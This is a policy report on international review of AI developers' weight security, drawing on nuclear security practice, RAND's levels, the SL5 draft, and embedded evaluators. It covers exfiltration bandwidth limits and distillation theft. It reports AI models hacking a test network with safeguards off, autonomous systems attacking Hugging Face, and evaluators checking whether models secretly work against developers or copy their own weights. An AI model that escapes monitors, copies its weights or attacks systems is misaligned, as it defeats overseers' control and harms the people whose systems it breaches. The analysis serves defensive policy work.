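The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has the same aim. Version 0.1 of its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March 2026. The acknowledgements include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, but this does not mean they endorse the text. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, so that a developer could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

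Thiergart and colleagues propose defences against an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. Under their proposal, the developer's research network has no connection to the outside world. The weights are kept within that network in "enclaves", each confined to a single building, which run only software that the developer has tested and signed. Two vetted people must be present in the secure areas at all times, and wireless devices are banned.

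A physical limit on the data leaving each enclave is meant to stop a theft even if every other defence fails. At a limit of a million bits a second, a one-terabyte file (eight trillion bits) would take about 93 days to leave, and somebody would have a good chance of noticing. The limit is much harder to apply to a public service. A model producing a million tokens a second for customers would send out roughly 32 million bits of text a second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would need only about three days. This helps to explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, which some thought extremely useful and others thought ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

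The draft largely avoids the problem because its main case is a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research. Even such a company would have to use encrypted disks for larger transfers between enclaves, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

The draft is more exact in one respect than the nuclear convention, which sets no response times. It requires guards to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is out in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away. A reviewer could check this by timing the guards. The figures come from American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence.

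That origin would be a drawback in an international text. The draft adapts those intelligence rules and adds to a catalogue of security controls published by the American standards agency, NIST. French or Chinese developers might follow much of the draft in practice, but their governments are unlikely to accept it as the standard for judging them. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its secure areas.

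No one can yet meet some of the standard's requirements. The AI chips on sale do not provide all the protection it calls for, and no one can reliably detect training data that an attacker has tampered with. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether a private company can, without government help, vet its staff well enough to keep out foreign agents.

RAND has extended its scale from weights to the research ideas behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out five "insight security levels" and 44 ways ideas can leak. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are also in documents, chat messages and its researchers' memories. The main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the top two levels, this could mean restricting researchers' travel and conversations.

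The insight levels assume that a company already protects its weights, but it can aim for different levels for its weights and its ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of SL4 for weights and only the second level for ideas. An international standard should also keep the two separate. A foreign reviewer cannot memorise a terabyte of numbers but could easily remember a training method, so companies would probably let reviewers inspect their weight security long before their research.

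### What developers have already promised

RAND noted in 2024 that several developers had published policies tying security to the risk a model posed. These policies often named the attackers to defend against but had not yet set out concrete measures for doing so.

The policies still varied widely in 2025. Google DeepMind planned SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo objected that SL2 would stop professional opportunists but not criminal syndicates or insiders. He found that OpenAI's framework committed the company to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Anthropic's policy that year was more specific about attackers. Its third safety level was meant to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not state programmes that singled out the company.

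A company can rewrite its own framework at any time. If a review team used that framework as its standard, it would learn whether the company keeps its promises, which is useful, but the company could improve its result by promising less.

The EU's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. That term is about as vague as "effective" in the nuclear convention. A code of practice published in July 2025 adds some detail, and developers can sign it to show that they comply.

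Under the code's chapter on safety and security, each signatory sets a security goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any others the signatory expects. The code also lists measures, such as a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encryption, and limits on the people and software that can reach them. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

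Of the existing commitments, this one would be the most useful to a review team, because it names specific attackers and includes measures a visitor can check. It is weakest on the most capable attackers. Each company judges for itself which attackers to expect beyond those named, so two signatories with equally capable models could disagree about whether to expect foreign intelligence services.

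The American commitments are newer and vaguer. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page text calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight. The controls are supposed to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to keep them from breaking into other people's computers.

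Mascellino describes the accord as dealing with harm that a model might cause, and he does not mention the theft of weights or any attacker. Neither does Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

The companies later agreed to publish a roadmap for their technical controls by 31 December 2026 and to have "minimum internal standards" for them by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These standards are voluntary and internal to each company. They could still cover weight security, since someone who steals a model also escapes the controls on its use. The signatories have also promised to meet regularly to set shared standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on what kind of attacker to defend against. Until they do, a reviewer could check whether a company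 has met the January deadline but not whether its defences would stop a particular kind of thief.

### Translating nuclear concepts

Governments that wanted to write their own text could borrow the structure of the nuclear text. Four of its main ideas have rough equivalents in AI. One of them, the vital area, is a part of a nuclear site where sabotage could cause a serious release of radiation.

| Nuclear concept | Nearest AI equivalent | Where the pairing fails |
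|---|---|---|
| Design basis threat | A security level with its attacker | The strongest attackers are states, possibly including the developer's own |
| Categories of material | Tiers of model capability | Capability has no agreed unit and does not stay fixed |
| Vital areas | The places where weights are stored and run | The places multiply and move, and one forgotten copy is enough for a thief |
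| Material accounting | Logs of access and outgoing data | Copying leaves nothing missing |

A government uses secret intelligence to write a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that nuclear operators must defend against. AI companies have no such document and far less intelligence about attackers than a government has. RAND's security levels could fill part of the gap if a government decided which level each kind of model needs. Visiting reviewers could also read RAND's levels, which is an advantage over a design basis threat.

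The pairing fails when the government itself might steal the weights. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state acting in secret, and warns that companies will find protection much harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating domestically. Unlike a nuclear operator, a company in such a country could hardly rely on its government to describe the threat honestly.

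Nuclear material can be categorized by type and weight, so five kilograms of highly enriched uranium will still be in Category I in fifty years. Nobody can measure a model's capability in the same way. RAND calls the assessment of large-scale risk from models "a nascent field", and the SL5 draft leaves each company to decide which of its models qualify for protection.

A model's place in the ranking also changes. It can rise if the developer makes the model more capable with further training, and fall as rivals need less computing power to match it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original computing power, and would have much less reason to steal it. An AI standard would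 need to review its categories regularly and allow protection to be relaxed. The nuclear table allows protection to be relaxed only for some irradiated fuel.

A nuclear operator can mark its vital areas on a site plan, but an AI developer's weights may be spread across many sites. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the service to customers, and copies that other organisations run on their own premises. Several of these may be in data centres that the developer doesn't own, perhaps in another country. If one copy is on a poorly protected server, an attacker can steal it without having to breach the defences around the others. The enclaves in the SL5 draft most closely resemble vital areas because each has to fit inside one building.

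So a reviewer would have to check the inventory of copies of the weights before assessing physical or network security. The register in the European code would help, if it is complete.

Nuclear accounting compares records with measurements. If a store held 10 kilograms of plutonium, received 3 and shipped 1, it should now contain 12. If staff can find only 11, they investigate. A similar check would never reveal that somebody had copied a set of weights, so reviewers would instead have to examine who opened the files, which programs read them, and how much data left the network.

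Such logs are useful only if an intruder cannot alter them, so RAND recommends hardware protection for the logs at SL4. Even perfect logs could miss a slower kind of theft called distillation, in which someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains an imitation on the answers. The thief never copies the weights, and each answer looks like ordinary use. RAND's SL3 includes a cap on model use per set of login details, but a patient thief could spread the questions over many accounts.

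### How quickly the attackers improve

By the end of 2026, the leading AI models were much better at hacking than the best models had been that spring. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network built by the AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the British government. On 1 December, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network, Zero Energy.

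Earlier test networks were built with weaknesses for the attacker to find. The designers of Zero Energy, a test network resembling a company's, assessed the likely threats, had the security design reviewed, and left no deliberate way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra got through the network in all 12 of its attempts without human help. The quickest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute put the median cost at $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

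The conditions favoured the attacker. No security team was watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. The result therefore does not show that a customer of OpenAI could break into a well-defended AI company.

The missing safeguards are less reassuring when the concern is stolen weights, because a thief who had removed a stolen model's safeguards could use it to attack the next developer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

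The test also exposes a weakness in RAND's scale, which puts attackers in a single ranking and so assumes that skill, staff and money broadly rise together. That assumption fails when a model can do skilled work for $168, because a small criminal group can now run many attacks at once without hiring anyone. The group would still lack a state's other means, such as planted employees, intercepted equipment and legal cover. RAND's experts scored what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND expected the feasibility of some methods to change substantially. A company that met the 2024 SL3 list may therefore no longer be safe from the attackers RAND matched to that list. Someone now needs to repeat the scoring, especially for methods that involve finding flaws in software.

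### Keeping a standard current

Nuclear guidance changes slowly. The IAEA published the fifth revision of its main recommendations on physical protection, INFCIRC/225, in 2011 and held its first meetings on revising that version in 2025. On the same schedule, if governments agreed on a text for model weights in 2026, they would begin to discuss changes in 2040.

The nuclear text has survived partly because each state writes its own description of the attacker, called a design basis threat, and can update it without asking anyone else. A standard for weights could be divided similarly. Governments would agree on the lasting parts, such as the duty to know where every copy is and to protect each model against a named attacker. A smaller technical group would rewrite the description of the attackers at least once a year, and sooner after a result like December's. Most of this description could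 be public, unlike a design basis threat. Governments would find it hard to give a technical group that much freedom, because describing a stronger attacker would raise costs for their own companies.

Some measures also stay useful longer than others. A rule about how quickly to install software updates depends on how fast attackers find flaws, and AI is shortening that time. A cable that can carry only a million bits a second imposes the same limit however skilled the thief is. Isolated networks, limits on outgoing data and keeping few copies of the weights should stay useful as models improve, although none of them protects against a bribed employee with the right access. A text that governments can rarely change should focus mostly on these longer-lasting measures.

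The same models could also provide a performance test, which the nuclear convention lacks. A developer could have the best available model attack a copy of its network, with its usual security staff on duty, and repeat the attack whenever a stronger model appears. At the prices in the British test, it could afford to do this often. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who have to evaluate and approve them first, and a standard that required such tests would narrow that gap. A failed attack would show only that one model did not find a way in under those conditions, and the test would not measure the risk of theft by insiders. But a reviewer could read the result, and compare it with the previous year's, without learning the network's design.

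## Who reviews AI developers' security now, and what international bodies have been proposed?

By the end of 2026, several outside groups were working inside the leading AI companies or were about to start. Most study how models behave, for example whether a model deceives its users or works against its developer. Reviews of how well a company protects its model weights from theft are mostly commercial, and companies seldom publish the results.

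The new reviews emphasise behaviour partly because people were worried about developers losing control of their own models. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the details alarmed people in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In September, both OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies.

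### METR's staff at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, seems to have the widest access of any outside reviewer. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

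METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

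Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But METR's staff are there at the company's invitation, and in that respect they are more like an IPPAS team than bank examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers.

A company's redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, a broader right than the one the company described in October. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

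METR was still free to state its main conclusions, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what was left out. That is more than they usually learn from an IAEA announcement about a mission. A public report on how well a developer protects its model weights would probably have to leave out even more, because the details needed to convince readers could also help someone steal the weights.

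METR's task is to assess Anthropic's models, its safety practices and its handling of risk, according to Sizov. That could include how Anthropic guards its weights, though the October assessment was about research speed. In February and March 2026, METR had run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents used inside a company would act against the company's intentions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. The pilot shows that four competitors will accept the same outside reviewer, at least on this subject.

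The consultancy Accenture will also test Anthropic's models and their safeguards, and assess whether the models behave as intended, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. That is about $200 million a year each, several times the 28 million euros that the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund allotted for all its projects in 2024. Lack of money is therefore unlikely to be why reviewers don't examine the security of model weights, which is not among the tasks listed for Accenture.

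### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are to evaluate the alignment of its models (whether the models pursue what their developers intend), the safeguards around them and the systems that monitor them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

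- **Apollo Research** will look for signs that models could secretly work against OpenAI, and assess whether the company's safeguards would detect it.
- **METR** will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by reward, for bad behaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed. It also expects to test the monitors themselves.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
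- **Transluce** will check whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests measure what they should.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If they work there full time, the project will take about 520 person-days. That is more than the total for the five IPPAS missions the IAEA completed in the year to June 2025, which took between 250 and 450 person-days, with five to nine experts working for ten days on each.

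None of the four projects covers protection against outside thieves, bribed staff or compromised suppliers. They overlap with weight security in one way, because a model running inside the company could try to copy its own weights to an outside server. Apollo Research and METR are testing defences that might catch this, but monitoring models would do little to stop an engineer from copying the weights to a hard disk.

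Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It decides whether to grant requests for more access. It sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, even though it will examine at least one of them.

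The host of a nuclear mission has similar control over the team and the information it receives. But Transluce will say publicly what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. It will also give its full findings, including anything redacted from the public version, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the equipment.

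OpenAI published its expectations of assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of its seven principles is that the company should have time to fix problems before a report about them appears. Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw, but the company could also use it to put off an embarrassing report, so its length matters.

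In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access" for assessors, and some safety researchers think the company has already retreated from that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that none of them can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed from its safety staff, called the promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. The critics are right about access for at least one assessor, Transluce, which says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

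### Auditors under the White House accord

The accord that six companies signed in September also requires an outside auditor. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December 2026 to hire one, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

Anthropic describes the duty as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", and an evaluator may only test models. OpenAI presents its four assessors as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. If OpenAI is right, a company could meet the deadline without any outsider examining how it stores its weights.

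The companies' minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so an auditor who starts work on time will at first have no agreed minimum to check the company against. The companies also choose their own auditors. Because the accord is voluntary, the results may go only to the company unless its agreement with the auditor provides for wider sharing.

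Governments may later play a larger role. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### Government institutes

Some governments have their own technical bodies for testing AI. By September 2024, ten countries and the EU's AI Office had formed an international network of these bodies, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

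These institutes mostly test models. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, published its December results on how well two OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network. The results should concern every company with something to steal, including OpenAI, but they do not measure OpenAI's own defences.

The institutes would still be an obvious source of reviewers. Staff who can build a test network without planting a way in, and then observe a model finding a way in, have much of the expertise needed to examine a real company's network. But they work for governments, so a company might hesitate to show its defences to a foreign institute with close links to an intelligence agency.

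### Commercial audits and penetration tests

Companies already pay for outside reviews of their security. RAND's scale includes such reviews from SL2 upwards, and companies that sell software to large businesses often need one to win customers. For a SOC 2 report, a common form in the US, an accountancy firm checks a company's controls against criteria set by the accountants' professional body. The company chooses which system the report covers, and customers usually have to agree to keep it confidential.

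ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, works in a similar way. A certification body audits the company and issues a certificate that states which parts of the business it covers. Neither scheme was designed to protect model weights. A company could pass both audits for the service its customers use without including the computers that train its next model.

A penetration test is more demanding. The company hires specialists to try to break in, limits what they may do, and normally keeps their report secret. Of the existing reviews, this one is closest to what a thief would do, and it goes further than an IPPAS mission.

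| Review | Who arranges it | Who sees the results | Who can hold information back | Does it cover protection of weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's access at Anthropic | Anthropic | The public, after redactions | Anthropic, within set categories | Possibly |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | Mostly the public, after redactions | OpenAI | Not in the first phase |
| SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit | The company | The company, and customers in part | The company | Only if the company includes it |
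| Penetration test | The company | The company | The company | Only if the company includes it |
| IPPAS mission, for comparison | The state | The state and a few IAEA staff | The state | Covers the nuclear equivalent |

In every AI review in the table, the company is the host. No foreign government takes part, and a government worried about the theft of another country's models learns only what the company decides to release.

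### Why reviewers have mostly studied models

Researchers who advise on the new arrangements have also focused on the models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends that developers start hosting assessments in three areas: the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions that apply to those agents, and model alignment. The second area is closely related to weight security, since an agent with permission to open the weights could leak them. But a review of agents would not cover the guards, the suppliers or most of the staff.

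GovAI also wants assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months, whereas IPPAS missions to the same country are years apart.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher who writes about AI risk, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is "putting the cart before the horse". She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to pass them. Companies also do not usually make structured claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute.

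Her objection has much less force against reviews of weight security. An auditor can list the copies of a model, find out who can open them and measure how much data leaves the building. Specialists have done similar work in banks and defence companies for decades. Yet AI companies mostly keep their security private and have instead invited outsiders to review their models, for which the methods are weaker. One likely reason is that describing a company's defences would help thieves. Another is that the public, alarmed by what models had done, pressed for reviews of them.

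### A proposal for full audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) contains the most detailed plan for combining the two subjects. It defines frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and ...", together with an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available. Auditors would need deep access to non-public information.

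The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended behaviour, information security failures (including theft of a model or users' data), and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. For each risk, auditors would check the company's claims and then compare its practice with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

If a company says that its weights exist only in two data centres, the auditors would first look for copies elsewhere. They would then assess whether security at the two data centres is good enough, since it could be poor even if the company's statement is true. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at the company as a whole, because a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it, for example if it is stolen.

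Four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit deserves, based on how thoroughly the auditor checked. RAND's security levels instead measure how strong the defences are.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Considerable reliance on information from the company | The peak of current practice, and a starting point for frontier AI generally |
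| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at its risks | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An outsider would need a developer's ratings on both scales to judge how safe its weights are. A developer might have defences at SL3 that only its own staff have checked, or defences at SL2 that an auditor has examined at AAL-2. IPPAS missions would probably rank low for assurance because the host may withhold so much.

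Under the plan, a company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but should not be able to influence the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues point out that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. They would attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it automatically if those conditions no longer held. A finding about weight security might lapse, for instance, when the company moved a model to a new data centre.

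The plan also includes an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. People moving between auditing and the AI industry would have to wait before starting the new job.

Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have since begun assessing AI companies and could gain from a larger market for audits. The paper states that authorship does not imply endorsement by an author's organisation, or even agreement with every claim. Its case for independence applies equally to these groups. Brundage and colleagues say other ways of paying auditors should be explored urgently, so that auditors depend less on the companies they examine.

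Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has raised two practical problems that apply to such audits, EconoTimes reports: inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and reproducing a test may require access to the model's weights. Giving reviewers copies of the weights creates a security risk, because each copy is another that could be stolen. Reviewers who work on the company's premises avoid this risk, and GovAI lists stronger security controls among the advantages of embedding reviewers in the company.

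The plan relies on private auditors, partly to avoid depending entirely on governments for expertise, but a foreign government might be reluctant to accept their findings. If an American firm audited an American developer and published a summary, officials in Brazil or India would have to trust both companies. An international body could give those officials more reason to trust the findings, provided their own experts could take part.

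### Belfield's International AI Agency

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed an International AI Agency in 2024. Like the IAEA, it would have two jobs. It would promote research and share the benefits of AI, and it would develop safeguards and monitor whether countries complied with them.

Belfield expects the agency to grow in five phases:

1. Government institutes run their first evaluations of leading models.
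2. The institutes develop their international network.
3. Governments develop safeguards through a series of AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor compliance.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

Under Belfield's proposal, inspections would come last, after governments have had time to agree on what inspectors should look for. He accepts that building the institutions could take years or decades.

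Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would give countries a strong reason to join. Only countries whose system of AI regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips. He compares the agreement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. IPPAS has no comparable reward or penalty, so a state that never invites a mission misses only the advice.

This approach would put the most pressure on countries that import chips. The United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips, would have less to fear from losing access to foreign ones. China might see the agreement as an extension of the American export controls that already apply to it, especially since Belfield describes it as building on them.

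### What the agency would check

Belfield would address the theft of model weights at the national level, with governments requiring companies to report how they protect their weights and tightening the rules as models became more capable. He wrote in 2024 that no company had reached SL3, one of RAND's security levels. He thinks companies may need help from their own country's intelligence agencies to reach SL4 and SL5.

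The international agency would then certify the country's whole system of regulation. This resembles the national review in an IPPAS mission, but an IPPAS team only gives advice, while a country that failed Belfield's review could lose its supply of chips. Officials facing that penalty would have good reason to hide weaknesses from the reviewers.

His data centre audits are closer to IAEA safeguards. They are meant to find large training runs that a company has not declared, much as IAEA inspectors look for undeclared nuclear material. In one method he describes, an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Inspectors could also check that nobody has tampered with the chips.

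Such methods are attractive because they reveal little about the company's work. But they would not do much to prevent theft, since a data centre could answer every challenge on time while an intruder copied the weights from its disks.

Belfield's plan depends on frontier AI remaining very expensive. He sets a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, about five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4, to decide which models need attention. Only five to ten companies would then need attention. He admits that the plan would be much less compelling if developers found better algorithms or could spread training over many smaller sites.

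Better algorithms are already a problem for a fixed computing threshold. At the pace that RAND's researchers cite, developers could soon build equally capable models with far less computing power and stay below the threshold. This matters less for securing model weights than for detecting secret training runs, because thieves have most to gain from the newest models, which would still be above the threshold.

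### Governments' positions

When Belfield wrote, governments seemed to be converging on computing power as a trigger for closer scrutiny. He found it used this way in an American executive order, the EU's AI Act, a draft Chinese law and the work of the British institute. But President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, and the White House now relies on the voluntary accord, which lets each company choose its auditor and gives foreign experts no role.

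China was not a member of the network of institutes in 2024, though it had committed to setting up its own institute. Belfield would build his agency from that network, so its early members would mostly be American allies. His separate proposal for a joint American and allied project to develop AI also starts with allies and leaves agreements with adversaries to the final phase.

The IAEA, by contrast, offered IPPAS missions to all its member states from the beginning, and the mission teams have included experts from rival countries. It could do so because it already had a broad membership and was offering only advice. A new AI agency would start without that membership, and certification that affected a country's chip supply would give governments much more to argue about before they joined.

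## How would an advisory mission to an AI developer work?

An invited review would avoid most of the obstacles facing an agency like Belfield's. The mission described here is hypothetical, and its design draws on IPPAS and on recent proposals for giving outsiders access to AI developers.

Suppose a developer has one of the world's ten most capable models and keeps the weights private. It trains its models in two data centres of its own and serves customers from rented cloud servers, some of them abroad. It says it protects its weights at SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop criminals and disloyal staff. Its government has an institute that tests AI models, but no regulator for their security.

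### Who sends the invitation?

In nuclear security, the government invites the team, and a national authority with legal powers receives the advice. A government could also invite a mission to an AI developer. This would show other countries that the state supported the review, and officials could involve the police and counterintelligence agencies. But the developer's government has no suitable authority to receive the advice, and it may have no right to give a foreign team access to a private company.

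The developer could instead invite a team itself, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with their evaluators. That would be quicker but would leave the company in control. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can already substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. A team invited only by the company would also have no government to advise on matters that only a state can handle, such as checking whether job applicants have links to foreign intelligence services.

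It is best for the developer and the government to invite the mission jointly. The developer agrees to open its premises, and the government names an official to receive advice about national rules. The mission's first recommendations would probably include giving a public body permanent responsibility for AI developers' security. However, a joint invitation lets either party delay or narrow the mission. If they can't agree, a mission invited by the developer alone would still be worthwhile, provided the public knows that the government took no part.

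### Who organises the mission?

AI has no counterpart to the IAEA division that receives requests for nuclear missions. Governments could create one or use existing institutions.

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose a network of such institutions for a different purpose. Some papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, make claims about the safety of AI models that rest on evidence too dangerous to publish. Under the proposal, independent experts would check that evidence in confidence, on secure premises provided by national AI institutes, evaluators such as METR and university laboratories. The proposal's term for these institutions is "secure-review hosts", although in IPPAS the host is the party under review.

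Under this plan, the conference organisers assign each paper to the institution with the most relevant expertise. Authors can't choose a lenient reviewer, but they have seven days to object on grounds such as a conflict of interest. A network would also survive if one government closed its institute or cut its budget.

Security missions could borrow both the network and the assignment rule. A small secretariat would receive the joint invitation and ask an institute in a third country to lead. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors send their material to the reviewing institution, but a security team should examine the material at the developer's site and leave it there.

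Separate institutes might judge similar companies differently. To address this, Vishwarupe and colleagues would have a central panel check a sample of the reviewers' verdicts. Central checks are harder for security missions, because an office with reports on the weaknesses of ten AI developers would be a prime target for thieves. The secretariat could compare findings after the institutes had removed names and technical details.

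### Who sits on the team?

The mission has eight experts: a leader, a specialist in regulation, two in networks and cloud computing, and one each in hardware, physical security, staff vetting and attack testing. The leader's institute makes the arrangements.

Anthropic says evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate. Vishwarupe and colleagues would go further and exclude academics who had received money from a leading AI developer in the previous 24 months. They would also require reviewers to step aside if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years or had close family at the company.

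Rules like these would exclude many of the people who know most about protecting model weights, because they work for developers. Vishwarupe and colleagues would admit industry researchers as non-voting consultants. That may work for a scientific paper, but on a security mission a non-voting consultant would see the same network plans as everyone else. It would be safer to recruit people who have guarded valuable data at banks, chip makers or defence companies, and to accept former employees of rival developers only after a gap of about two years.

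The host also needs some say over who joins the review team, because it can withhold documents from reviewers it distrusts. But if it could refuse candidates secretly, it could keep out the most demanding expert. In this mission, the developer and the government may each refuse a candidate without giving reasons, as an IPPAS host can, but the public notice about the mission gives the number of refusals. One or two refusals would mean little, but a dozen would suggest that the host had picked its own reviewers.

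### What does the team examine?

A mission that covered only the developer's head office and policies would be cheap, but it could miss a badly protected copy of the weights on someone else's server. A full review of the national rules, the company, every data centre and every supplier would take months.

The mission starts with the developer's register of copies, from which the team chooses the sites. In an IPPAS mission, by contrast, the host must agree to each site before the team arrives. The developer can still refuse a site, but the team records the refusal.

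| Working day | Activity |
|---|---|
| 1 | Government: legal duties, staff vetting, warnings about threats |
| 2 | The register of copies, and a search for copies that are not on it |
| 3–4 | Head office: documents, interviews and observation |
| 5 | One of the developer's own data centres |
| 6 | One cloud site that holds the weights |
| 7 | Results of an attack test |
| 8–10 | Drafting, and discussion with the host |

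The cloud site is the most awkward part because it belongs to a supplier that has other customers to protect and has not invited the team. The team could rely on the supplier's existing audit certificates, but these may not cover the machines that hold the weights. The developer should therefore ask for the supplier's consent before it sends the invitation, and future cloud contracts could include a right to such visits. If the servers are in the second country, that government should at least know that the team is coming.

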